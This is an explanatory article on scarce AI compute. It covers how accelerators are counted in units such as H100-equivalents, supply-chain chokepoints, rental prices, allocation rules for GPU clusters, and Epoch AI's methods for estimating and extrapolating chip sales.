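# How Scarce AI Compute Is Forecast and Allocated, and Who Controls It

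## What is AI compute, and why is there not enough of it?

AI compute is the computing capacity of chips built or used to train and run artificial intelligence systems. Most of it comes from accelerators, which are chips designed for parallel arithmetic, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Since at least late 2024, buyers have wanted more of these chips than the industry could make, and a few companies and governments largely decide who gets them. Their decisions rely on forecasts of chip supply and demand.

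### What an accelerator does, and how to count it

Current AI systems are built on neural networks, programs that consist mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies the input by these weights and adds up the results, repeating these steps billions of times. An ordinary processor does a few of these steps at once, while an accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Training, in which developers adjust the weights until the outputs are good enough, can occupy thousands of accelerators for months. Running the trained model takes far less computation per answer, but each new request requires more computation.

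A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in a format that allows fractions. The amount of calculation in a job is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a machine is measured in FLOP per second. The two are easy to confuse because writers often abbreviate both as "FLOPS". Nvidia's H100, a 2022 accelerator, reaches about 990 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. A thousand H100s running for 30 days at 40% of that speed would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP.

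Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts usually convert them to a common unit. The H100-equivalent (H100e) expresses a chip's capacity as a multiple of one H100, so a chip 2.5 times as fast counts as 2.5 H100e. US export rules use another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For the H100 that is about 990 times 16, or roughly 15,800. The H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so switching to shorter numbers doesn't raise its TPP. Neither unit normally accounts for memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same processing speed as an H100 and much more memory, but it still counts as one H100e.

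### From a design to a working data centre

An accelerator begins as a design, and the companies that dominate chip design do not own the factories that make their chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, covers the four leading US designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Nvidia is by far the largest. It reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. Revenue does not show market share, but memory purchases give a closer indication of it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's share of world consumption of high-bandwidth memory rose from roughly 45% at the start of 2024 to over 75% at the end of 2025.

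The designer sends its plans to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The foundry prints the circuits onto discs of silicon, called wafers, and cuts each wafer into separate dies. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) had a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These figures cover chips of every kind and probably understate TSMC's share of AI chip production, since Epoch AI names TSMC as the only maker of the logic wafers for leading accelerators. TSMC depends on one company, ASML of the Netherlands, for the lithography machines that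 print the finest circuits.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from other factories. It is made of stacked memory dies and sits beside the processor, where it can supply data fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. Three companies make nearly all of it. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) puts their shares of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 50% for SK hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). The order is not very stable, as Samsung had 21% one quarter earlier. Shaik (2026), in *Samsung strengthens its position in the HBM market in Q2 2026*, attributes Samsung's new figure to the research firm Counterpoint.

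Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory stacks into one unit. It places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. TSMC's version is called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The research firm DIGITIMES forecasts 26 million high-end cloud accelerators for 2027 and expects TSMC to package 85.8% of them, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*.

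The finished accelerators are installed in servers in data centres, which need electricity on an industrial scale. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, cites an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. That share is too small to suggest a global power shortage, and Marciniak locates the problem in substations and transmission lines. A company can therefore own accelerators but be unable to get the grid connection it needs to run them. In West London, where data centres had taken up much of the local grid capacity, some housing developers were told they might wait until 2037 for a connection. In Ireland, where data centres used 22% of national demand in 2024, the regulator requires new ones to provide generation or storage to match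 their load.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures market concentration at most of these steps with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. A market with one seller scores 10,000, and US competition agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and HBM 4,174. Cloud computing scores 1,410, about the same as a market split equally among seven companies. These scores suggest that control over AI compute is most concentrated well upstream of the cloud companies that most users deal with. The HBM score has probably fallen since, because market shares for the second quarter of 2026 give a score of about 3,900.

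Akimitsu also argues that the danger of such a chokepoint is losing the input altogether, because a higher price for the input adds little to the cost of the final product. This is plausible for a refined mineral but less so for HBM. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips by the end of 2025.

### What scarcity means here

AI accelerators are available but scarce, because at the going price buyers want more than sellers can deliver, and sellers cannot add much capacity soon. A new factory takes years to build and equip. TSMC has about 20 under way around the world, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). Counterpoint expects memory supply to stay tight because the main new plants start production only in 2028, as IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026) reports. Until new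 plants open, a surge in demand leads to larger order backlogs, longer waits, rationing and higher prices.

The component in shortest supply changes over time. According to Epoch AI, packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four US designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. Memory became the tighter limit later in 2025. Logic wafers were less of a constraint, because the four designers used only about 11% of the leading-edge supply and could outbid phone and PC makers for more. Their room to expand this way is shrinking as newer accelerators move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, one of its most advanced.

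By the second half of 2026, all of these inputs were in short supply at the same time. In July, the newsletter *Sold Out* (aicentral, 2026) reported that TSMC had sold its CoWoS capacity through the end of the year and committed all of its 3-nanometre output for 2026. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that both were still scarce, along with the newer 2-nanometre process. The chipmaking equipment that would relieve the shortage now takes up to eight months to arrive, up from three to six, according to Tom's Hardware's October article *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. The price increase in the title comes from supply-chain sources, and TSMC has not confirmed it.

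Large customers respond by reserving supply years ahead. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and capacity reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $119 billion six months earlier (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear contracts for memory. Such contracts give suppliers a reason to expand, but they also leave less supply for later buyers.

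Customers who buy access to AI models face rationing too. According to aicentral, Google told Meta in March 2026 that it could not supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy, and Meta told its employees to use less. Google was itself short of compute and was paying the rocket company SpaceX $920 million a month to use 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, or about $11.50 per GPU per hour.

### Rental prices as a sign of scarcity

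Accelerator rents respond to a shortage faster than factory output does, and in 2026 they mostly rose. The hourly rent for a B300, one of Nvidia's most advanced accelerators, rose from $4.55 in late 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026, then fell to $7.19 in late November. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* cites these figures from an index kept by the start-up Liquid Compute. Nebius, which rents out accelerators, raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia models by between 17% and 21% from 1 October, according to Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.

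The level of rents is harder to determine than their direction. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions put an H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. The gap is wider for the B300. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an "implied" rent of $10.85 on 28 November, about 50% higher than Liquid Compute's figure from a few days earlier. Readers therefore cannot safely compare rents from different indexes. S&P Global Energy, whose Platts division publishes reference prices for commodities such as gas and power, has begun daily price assessments for four Nvidia GPU models, hoping to supply a common standard.

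B300 rents dipped in November because of a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires certain overseas data centres that do substantial business with Chinese customers to obtain licences before they buy advanced American chips. Mint reports that operators who had bought B300s to rent to Chinese companies began looking for other customers, and that thousands of the chips came up for sale. Inside China, B300s became more expensive instead. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026), a second-hand account of reporting by the *South China Morning Post*, puts the price of a server with eight B300s at about $3 million there, against $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States. The Chinese figure comes from three resellers in an illicit trade, so it is a rough indication at best. Still, a gap that large suggests that shortages and prices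 differ from one market to another. Nvidia said in November that demand for its processors still exceeded supply. It has an interest in saying so, but rents for the B200, H100 and H200 all rose in the last week of the month, while B300 rents fell.

### Who decides, and what they hand out

Companies at each stage of the AI compute supply chain can decide who gets less than they need. First, the foundry TSMC divides its wafers and packaging among chip designers. Chen reports that Nvidia and Apple hold the largest shares and that Amazon's chip unit has recently gained more. Designers then choose among their customers. In the quarter to October, 56% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue came from hyperscalers, the largest operators of data centres, and the rest came from smaller clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises. Cloud companies split their accelerators between their own products and the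 customers who rent from them. Finally, AI developers divide their compute among training new models, research and serving users. Governments influence every stage by subsidising factories and public computing centres and by restricting who may buy or rent chips.

Customers can get compute by buying chips, renting them, or using a finished AI service. A buyer owns the chip, bears the risk that it loses value, and has to find power and a building for it. A renter pays by the hour or signs a fixed-term contract, and the cloud company keeps the hardware. A user of a finished AI service, as Meta was with Gemini, buys only the output and controls no chips. At the US prices above, a B300 bought as part of a server costs about $96,000 to $150,000, as much as renting one continuously for 18 to 29 months at $7.19 an hour, not counting the owner's spending on electricity and staff. The difference between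 buying and renting also matters for policy, because a rule that covers only sales still allows renting. The US rule of November 2026 was an attempt to close this gap.

### Two different forecasting problems

Forecasting compute can mean either of two tasks. The first is estimating how much AI compute the world will have in one, three or ten years. Forecasters need evidence about factories, memory, packaging, power and investment, and they usually count in chips or H100-equivalents. Even TSMC, the best-placed company, finds this difficult. Cliff Hou, a senior executive there, said that by July 2026 the company's expected need for equipment had reached 1.9 times its original estimate, Tom's Hardware reports. A forecast that is too low leaves the world short of compute for years, because new capacity takes so long to build, while one that is too high can ruin investors. Marciniak notes that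 US telecommunications companies raised their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000 on optimistic forecasts of internet traffic, then cut it to $49 billion by 2002 as several of them failed. Their unused fibre-optic cable at least kept much of its value for later, whereas accelerators age much faster.

The other task is to predict how much of a particular cluster, a group of accelerators that work together, its users will want in the coming hours or weeks. The stock of chips is nearly fixed over that period. The operator estimates demand in chip-hours, using records of how many accelerators past jobs used and for how long. Mistakes show up within the day as idle machines or a queue. The operator can respond quickly by lowering a team's quota, the limit on what it may use, or by renting out idle chips cheaply as spot capacity, which it can take back at short notice.

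## Is a count of AI compute, or of who gets it, neutral?

Forecasts of the world's chip supply and of one cluster's demand both rely on counts of compute. Whoever makes a count has to choose a unit and decide at what point to include a chip. If supply falls short, someone also has to choose a rule for dividing it. Each of these choices can change the result a great deal, even when the chips stay the same.

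### The unit: arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth

Nvidia's H20 chip shows how much a count of compute depends on the unit. IFP, a US think tank, describes it as a downgraded relative of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. Nvidia greatly reduced the chip's arithmetic speed but gave it fast memory. The figures below compare the two chips. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can move data between its memory and its arithmetic units.

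| | H100 | H20 | H20 as a multiple of one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | 296 | 0.15 |
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 148 | 0.15 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 | 1.19 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 | 1.20 |

The H20 figures come from a leaked slide in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market*, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* repeats most of them as official. Nvidia advertises an 8-bit speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second for the H100, but according to a footnote in its datasheet, that is the speed with sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero. Without sparsity, the speed is half as high. A reader who missed the footnote would count an H20 as one thirteenth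 of an H100 instead of about one seventh.

An H20 therefore counts as 0.15 H100e by speed and 1.19 by bandwidth. Which figure is more useful depends on the job. During training, a chip uses each weight it fetches from memory on many examples at once, so arithmetic takes most of the time and speed is the better unit. The training job in the previous section would take a thousand H100s 30 days and a thousand H20s about 200 days at the same efficiency.

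When a chip runs a language model for a single user, by contrast, its speed depends mostly on how fast it can read memory. The model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time, and the chip has to read the weights from memory again for each one. A model with 70 billion weights stored as 8-bit numbers takes up 70 gigabytes, which fits on either chip. An H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read those weights and an H20 about 17.5, while the arithmetic for one token takes less than half a millisecond on either. The H20 is therefore faster for a single user, with a maximum of 57 tokens per second against the H100's 48.

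But operators usually serve many users at once, grouping requests so that one reading of the weights produces a token for every user in the group. As the group grows, the reading time stays the same but the amount of arithmetic rises. On these specifications, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous requests and the H100 at about 295, and the H100 is faster once the group exceeds about 44. Real systems fall short of these ceilings, partly because each conversation takes up memory of its own. Still, bandwidth is the better unit for small groups and arithmetic speed for very large ones. For running models, an H20 may be worth anything from 0.15 to 1.19 of an H100, depending on the size of the group.

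Whether chips are counted by speed or by memory bandwidth can reverse a ranking of countries. Suppose one country has 100,000 H100s and another has 400,000 H20s. The second country is behind by speed, with the equivalent of about 60,000 H100s, but ahead by bandwidth, with the equivalent of about 478,000.

Counts based on actual sales depend just as much on the measure used. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales estimates puts H20 sales in spring 2025 at $4.6 billion. At the price of about $12,000 per chip that Wccftech reported after orders opened, that is roughly 380,000 chips. They would add about 57,000 H100e to China's total if measured by speed and about 460,000 if measured by bandwidth.

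Some estimates start from revenue instead. Epoch AI estimated sales from 2023 to mid-2024 by dividing Nvidia's chip revenue by an assumed H100 price of $20,000 to $40,000. This method would count the $4.6 billion of H20 sales as 115,000 to 230,000 H100e. Epoch AI warned that the method does not suit the H20, whose price does not match its speed, but judged that the chip made up too little of Nvidia's sales to matter much. The H20 made up about 13% of compute sales in the period to April 2025, which is enough to distort a total for China even if it barely affects a total for the world.

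Chinese buyers paid $12,000 for an H20, which counts as 0.15 H100e. At that rate, the speed of one H100 cost them about $80,000, two to four times the price of an actual H100. They may have valued the H20's memory, or they may have had few legal alternatives.

Analysts who count chips by speed can still disagree about which speed to use. Epoch AI's estimate for mid-2024 used 16-bit speed, while its *FAQ* on chip ownership now defines the H100e by 8-bit speed without sparsity. This doesn't change the H20's count, but a chip that matched the H100 on 16-bit numbers and ran no faster on 8-bit ones would drop from one H100e to half. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, converts chips by TPP, the measure in US export rules. He considers TPP most relevant to training and "a strong proxy" for running models, but he switches to memory bandwidth when he estimates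 how many AI research assistants a company could run. The proxy can fail for chips like the H20, whose memory is unusually fast for its computing speed.

Growth rates also depend on the unit. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which adds memory and communication between chips to arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index. Capacity in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. If these trends continued for two more years, capacity would reach 21 times today's level by the index, but about seven times in 8-bit operations.

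Counting whole chips avoids these conversions, but "a GPU" can mean either a processor die or an accelerator package, which can hold several dies. According to TechRadar's *1.58-million-staff Amazon will soon have more Nvidia GPUs than employees*, Nvidia announced in 2025 that it would count each die in its Rubin generation as a GPU, then went back to counting packages before January 2026. The same rack's name changed from NVL144 to NVL72. In August 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, agreed to deploy two million more Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028, and neither company has said how it counts them. Part of the order is for Rubin Ultra, which has four dies per package, so a million Rubin Ultra "GPUs" could mean a million packages or 250,000.

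### The boundary: when a chip starts to count

The AWS deal also raises the question of when to count a chip as part of the supply. An analyst can count chips once they are ordered, delivered, connected to power, or assigned to a job, or only while they are computing. Each choice gives a smaller total than the one before.

Orders show what buyers intend, and a chipmaker needs them to plan production. They reveal little about present capacity. The two million GPUs in the AWS deal, for example, are a plan for the next two years. Epoch AI's totals mostly count deliveries, because it derives them from the revenue that Nvidia and other vendors report, which vendors book when they hand hardware to their immediate customer. That customer may be a server assembler, so the chips can be weeks or months away from a working data centre. The totals exclude vendors' unsold stock. For a few owners, such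 as xAI, Epoch AI uses the capacity of operating data centres instead, so a comparison between companies can set one company's delivered chips against another's operating capacity.

Amazon provided a large example of the gap between delivered and powered chips in October 2026. According to internal emails from August reported by *Business Insider*, AWS expected about $5 billion of racks that month under a process called Early Rack Receipt. The racks contained GB300s, systems built around Nvidia's B300-generation chips. One email projected another $3 billion a month for the foreseeable future. Amazon had previously paid for racks only once they were installed, according to TechRadar's *Is the GPU stock crisis down to real shortages*. People familiar with the matter said in Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026) that some sites had floor space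 for more racks but no electricity to run them, so finished equipment waited in intermediate warehouses. One team had no "clear forecasted path" for installing its racks.

Amazon disputes that it lacks an overall plan. In IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*, a spokesperson calls it "best business practice" to keep finished hardware near its installation site. IBTimes UK also notes that the emails do not show that all the racks were idle. The $5 billion is therefore an upper limit on the August equipment waiting for power, and the actual amount is unknown.

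At the US server prices in the previous section, $5 billion would still buy roughly 33,000 to 52,000 B300s. A GB300 rack holds 72 GPUs and can draw up to 142 kilowatts, so that many chips would need about 65 to 100 megawatts. Epoch AI's method counts the chips as soon as Nvidia books the sale, but AWS customers can't use them until they are powered on.

The number of chips in this position across the industry is much harder to determine. Ed Zitron, an analyst and critic of the AI build-out, estimated in September that $200 billion to $300 billion of chips might be in storage or without power, according to Infobae. The Amazon emails cover only a small fraction of that amount and don't support a figure for the whole industry. Morgan Stanley has warned, also according to Infobae, that US data centres will be short of 32 gigawatts of power through 2028, which makes further delays likely.

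An operator can assign a powered chip to a job, but the chip may still do little work. Duan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFS*, studied a working cluster of 10,365 GPUs in October 2024. The allocation rate, or share of chips assigned to a job, ranged from 63% for Nvidia's A800 to 85% for its A10. The paper also cites earlier research that found average utilization in such clusters rarely exceeds 30–40%. If both findings held for a cluster of 1,000 H800s, with an allocation rate of 68%, about 680 chips would be assigned, but the cluster would do the work of 300 to 400 fully busy chips.

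Even when utilization is low, large AI jobs may have to wait for chips. They often need all eight GPUs in a server at once and cannot use eight free GPUs scattered over eight servers. In the cluster that Duan and colleagues studied, about 70% of the units into which jobs were split requested a full eight-GPU server. The median eight-GPU job waited 4.8 hours, even though many chips had no job. An operator who reported only the number of free GPUs would understate the shortage users experienced.

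Whether managers count assigned chips or busy ones also affects what they try to improve. Duan and colleagues designed their scheduling system, GFS, to raise the allocation rate rather than utilization. That makes sense for a cloud company that earns money whenever a customer holds a chip. A government that had paid for a public cluster might care more about the work it produces.

Counting AI compute by owner gives different results from counting it by user. Epoch AI credits rented compute to the cloud company that owns it, so its count by owner gives OpenAI and Anthropic very little, although both use a great deal. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes the separate estimates by user that Epoch AI has since added. National shares also depend on whether ownership or use is counted. Dean puts the share of world compute owned by China's four largest technology companies at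 about 9%, and the share used by China at about 14% in late 2024. The higher figure includes about half of the compute he assigns to owners in the rest of the world, because he believes Chinese users relied on data centres in Malaysia and Singapore. Epoch AI's figure for China omits smuggled chips unless readers switch on a setting to include them.

Limiting purchases of AI compute requires counting who owns it, but judging what a country can train requires counting who uses it, including through machines rented abroad. Ownership is easier to document, which may explain why analysts often start there.

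### The rule: who gets less than they asked for

Even when everyone agrees on the unit and the boundary, there may be too little compute to meet every request. Suppose an operator has 1,000 identical GPUs, all powered and available. Teams A, B and C ask for 800, 300 and 100, a total of 1,200. The table shows how three common rules would divide the GPUs, both for these requests and if A asked for 1,600 instead.

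| Rule | A asks for 800: A / B / C | A asks for 1,600: A / B / C |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional shares | 667 / 250 / 83 | 800 / 150 / 50 |
| Max-min fairness | 600 / 300 / 100 | 600 / 300 / 100 |
| Strict priority, in the order A, B, C | 800 / 200 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 |

Proportional division gives every team the same fraction of its request. The supply covers 1,000 of the 1,200 GPUs requested, so each team gets five sixths of what it asked for. The team with the largest request falls short by the most GPUs.

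Max-min fairness raises all the teams' shares together from zero, and each team stops when it has all it wants. C stops at 100 GPUs and B at 300. A, which also has 300 by then, gets the remaining 300, for a total of 600. No team's share can then rise without taking GPUs from a team that has the same number or fewer. The whole shortage falls on A, the only team that wanted more than an equal third of the supply.

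Strict priority fills requests in a fixed order until nothing is left. If A is first, C gets nothing. If C is first and A last, A gets 600, B 300 and C 100, the same as under max-min fairness. So the order matters as much as the choice to use a priority rule.

If A needs 800 GPUs, proportional division gives it a reason to exaggerate. By asking for 1,600, it gets 800, while B and C lose a combined 133. They can protect themselves by doubling their own requests, which brings everyone back to 667, 250 and 83. The operator then records demand for 2,400 GPUs when the teams need only 1,200, and anyone who forecasts demand from those records will start from a false figure.

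Under max-min fairness, A gains nothing by asking for more, because B's and C's requests limit its share to 600. But the result depends on who counts as one team. If A split into four groups that each asked for 200 GPUs, each group would get 180, for a total of 720, and B would fall from 300 to 180. Under proportional division, A would gain nothing by splitting, because its total request would stay the same. An operator can protect max-min fairness against splitting by giving each department a fixed weight, but someone then has to set the weights.

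An operator could also raise the price until the teams want only 1,000 GPUs. Suppose B will pay up to $6 per GPU-hour, A up to $4 and C up to $3. Above $3, C drops out, but A and B together still want 1,100. At $4, A no longer minds giving up some of its GPUs, so B gets 300 and A gets the other 700. Teams have less reason to exaggerate their needs because they pay for what they request. But the GPUs go to whoever will pay most for them, which may reflect the size of a team's budget more than the value of its work. If C is a university group with a small grant, it gets nothing, however good its research is.

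Real clusters combine these rules. In the cluster that Duan and colleagues studied, high-priority jobs could take GPUs away from spot jobs, which generally cost 60–90% less than the standard rate. On average, about half of the spot jobs lost their GPUs, but the share ranged from about 2% at quiet times to 94% in late morning. The discount was therefore much more useful to people who could run their jobs at night than to those with a deadline at noon.

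Amazon's early purchases raise the question of whether chip buyers also ask for more than they need. Zitron argues that Nvidia makes them commit to excess orders or lose their place, but TechRadar treats this as speculation. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that capacity would fall short of demand this year and probably next year, which would explain the purchases without any pressure from Nvidia. Both explanations could be true, because a buyer with real demand still has a reason to order extra if it expects its supplier to cut every order by the same fraction.

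### Is allocation just a count?

Dividing compute involves more than bookkeeping, because someone must choose the unit, the boundary and the rule before anyone can calculate shares. Once an operator has published the supply, the requests and the rule, A, B and C can each work out their shares and catch a mistake. This protects the teams, since one that received 70 GPUs when the rule gave it 83 could prove that it had been given too few. But checking the sums doesn't test the choice of unit, boundary or rule.

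Evidence can help with some of these choices. If the purpose is to serve a chatbot's users, engineers can time an H20 and an H100 to see whether speed or bandwidth better predicts the results. That test cannot show whether a government should care more about serving users or training new models. The division rules involve fairness more directly. Proportional division treats every requested GPU alike, while max-min fairness treats every team alike. Priority ranks teams by how important somebody considers their work, and price ranks them by what they will pay. Depending on the rule, team C may get anything from 0 to 100 GPUs, and measuring the cluster cannot settle how many it deserves.

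One question under a US rule on chip exports to China is whether a sale would divert chips from American customers, but IFP points out that the rule contains no method for deciding this. IFP wrote its own definition, which counts a diversion if Chinese orders use up stock that US customers would otherwise buy, and so delay their orders, or if production for China takes up capacity that would otherwise make comparable or better chips for US customers. By this definition, it found only weak public evidence that selling existing stocks of the H200 at current prices would divert supply. A definition that also covered higher prices for US buyers might lead to a different finding from the same sales data.

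Supporters of fixed measures can accept all this and still make a good case for preferring a published unit to unexplained discretion. An official who decides case by case makes the same judgements about purpose and fairness, but in private, and can change them for a favoured applicant. With a published unit, a buyer can work out in advance whether a chip falls under a limit, outsiders can compare one year with the next, and a rejected applicant has something definite to challenge.

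A fixed unit makes a rule more predictable, but it can still favour one side and is easier to design around. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,370 against the H100's 15,800, so it looks weak to a regulator who checks only TPP, yet it can generate text faster for a single user. An official with discretion could have noticed the H20's memory and refused the sale, but that discretion would have left every other exporter less certain about what was allowed. A regulator could instead publish limits on both processing speed and memory bandwidth and set a date for reviewing them. Compliance could still be checked, and the gap that let the H20 through would be closed, although chip designers would then look for a way around both limits.

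## How do researchers forecast how many AI chips will be made?

Forecasters begin by estimating how many AI chips already exist, because chipmakers rarely publish unit sales. They can project this figure forward by trend extrapolation, which assumes that sales will keep growing at their past rate, or with a bottleneck model, which calculates how many chips the scarcest part of the supply chain will allow. The two methods give similar forecasts for a year or two ahead but very different ones for 2030.

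### Estimating the chips that already exist

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, estimates how many accelerators the largest designers have sold each quarter since 2022. The Nvidia estimate starts from the company's quarterly revenue from data-centre computing products, which Nvidia reports separately from networking equipment. Epoch AI subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, then divides the rest among chip models, mostly based on what Nvidia says when it announces its earnings. In the quarter to April 2025, for example, Nvidia said that its Blackwell generation (the B200 and its relatives) made up nearly 70% of compute revenue. Epoch AI then divides each model's revenue by the model's average price to estimate the number of chips sold, and multiplies that number by the chip's 8-bit speed relative to an H100 to get H100 equivalents (H100e).

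For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI estimates B300 sales of about $23.3 billion at an average price of $43,000, or 541,000 chips. A B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so these chips count as 1.37 million H100 equivalents. Much of the uncertainty comes from the price, which could plausibly be anywhere from $38,000 to $49,000. The same revenue would mean 612,000 chips at the lower price and 475,000 at the higher one. Epoch AI considers it 90% likely that the true number is in a slightly wider range, from 461,000 to 638,000. In most of its 90% ranges, the top is about twice the bottom.

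Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped four million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and the equivalent of three million Blackwell packages, excluding sales to China. The corresponding estimates from Epoch AI's model are 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell gap matters more, because another 460,000 packages at about 2.5 H100e each would add nearly 1.2 million H100e to the estimate. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or assumed too high a price for Blackwell.

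The other designers disclose less. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements about its AI revenue. It then divides that spending by an estimated price per chip, the cost of the parts plus Broadcom's profit margin, to get the number of chips. Its estimate for Amazon's Trainium chips relies mainly on one volume figure that Amazon disclosed, and its estimate for Huawei combines those of outside analysts.

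Two revisions in early 2026 show how much these weaker estimates can change. In January, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, new assumptions about how quickly Google switched to faster TPUs raised the estimate of total TPU computing capacity by 36%, but the estimated number of chips by only 5%. In March, Epoch AI used Amazon's disclosure to cut its Trainium2 estimate from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million, a reduction of about 740,000 H100e at 0.67 H100e per chip.

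The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports the database's first total, published on 8 January 2026. Epoch AI's quarterly table from three weeks later adds up to about 18 million H100e, partly because of the TPU revision. That table still included the higher Trainium2 figure and covered only part of the last quarter of 2025. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock had tripled during 2025. The table puts the stock at 6.9 million H100e at the end of 2024, which implies about 21 million a year later. The total assumes that no chip sold since 2022 has been retired, but this makes little difference while sales grow this fast.

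Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments reached the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, about 2.5 times the figure for the same quarter of 2025.

### Fitting a line to past sales

Trend extrapolation assumes that sales grow by a constant factor each year. This growth appears on an ordinary plot as a curve that keeps getting steeper, so forecasters plot the logarithm of sales instead. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to produce it, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3 and that of 10,000 is 4. Multiplying a number by 10 adds 1 to its logarithm, and doubling it adds about 0.30. Constant growth therefore adds the same amount to the logarithm each year, which produces a straight line whose slope forecasters can measure.

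Three quarters from Epoch AI's January table are enough to show the steps.

| Quarter | H100e sold | Base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 | 394,000 | 5.60 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 1,361,000 | 6.13 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 3,892,000 | 6.59 |

The usual method, least squares, chooses the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. With three points one year apart, the line's slope is half the difference between the last logarithm and the first, or about 0.50 a year. Raising 10 to that power gives a growth factor of 3.1 a year. Dividing 0.30, the logarithm of 2, by the slope gives a doubling time of about 0.6 years, or seven months.

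Epoch AI fitted this kind of line to all the quarters from 2022 to 2025 and found growth of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The doubling time was seven months, with an interval of six to eight. These intervals are wider when the points scatter further from the line, because a wider range of slopes then fits about equally well.

Small differences in the growth rate become large when a forecaster extends the trend line. After three years, sales would be 20 times as high at 2.7-fold annual growth, 36 times at 3.3-fold and 69 times at 4.1-fold. Even this range is probably too narrow. It leaves out the uncertainty in each quarter's chip count, and the standard calculation treats each quarter's distance from the line as unrelated to the next, although boom quarters tend to follow one another. Most importantly, the range is valid only if one growth rate applies throughout the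 period and continues afterwards.

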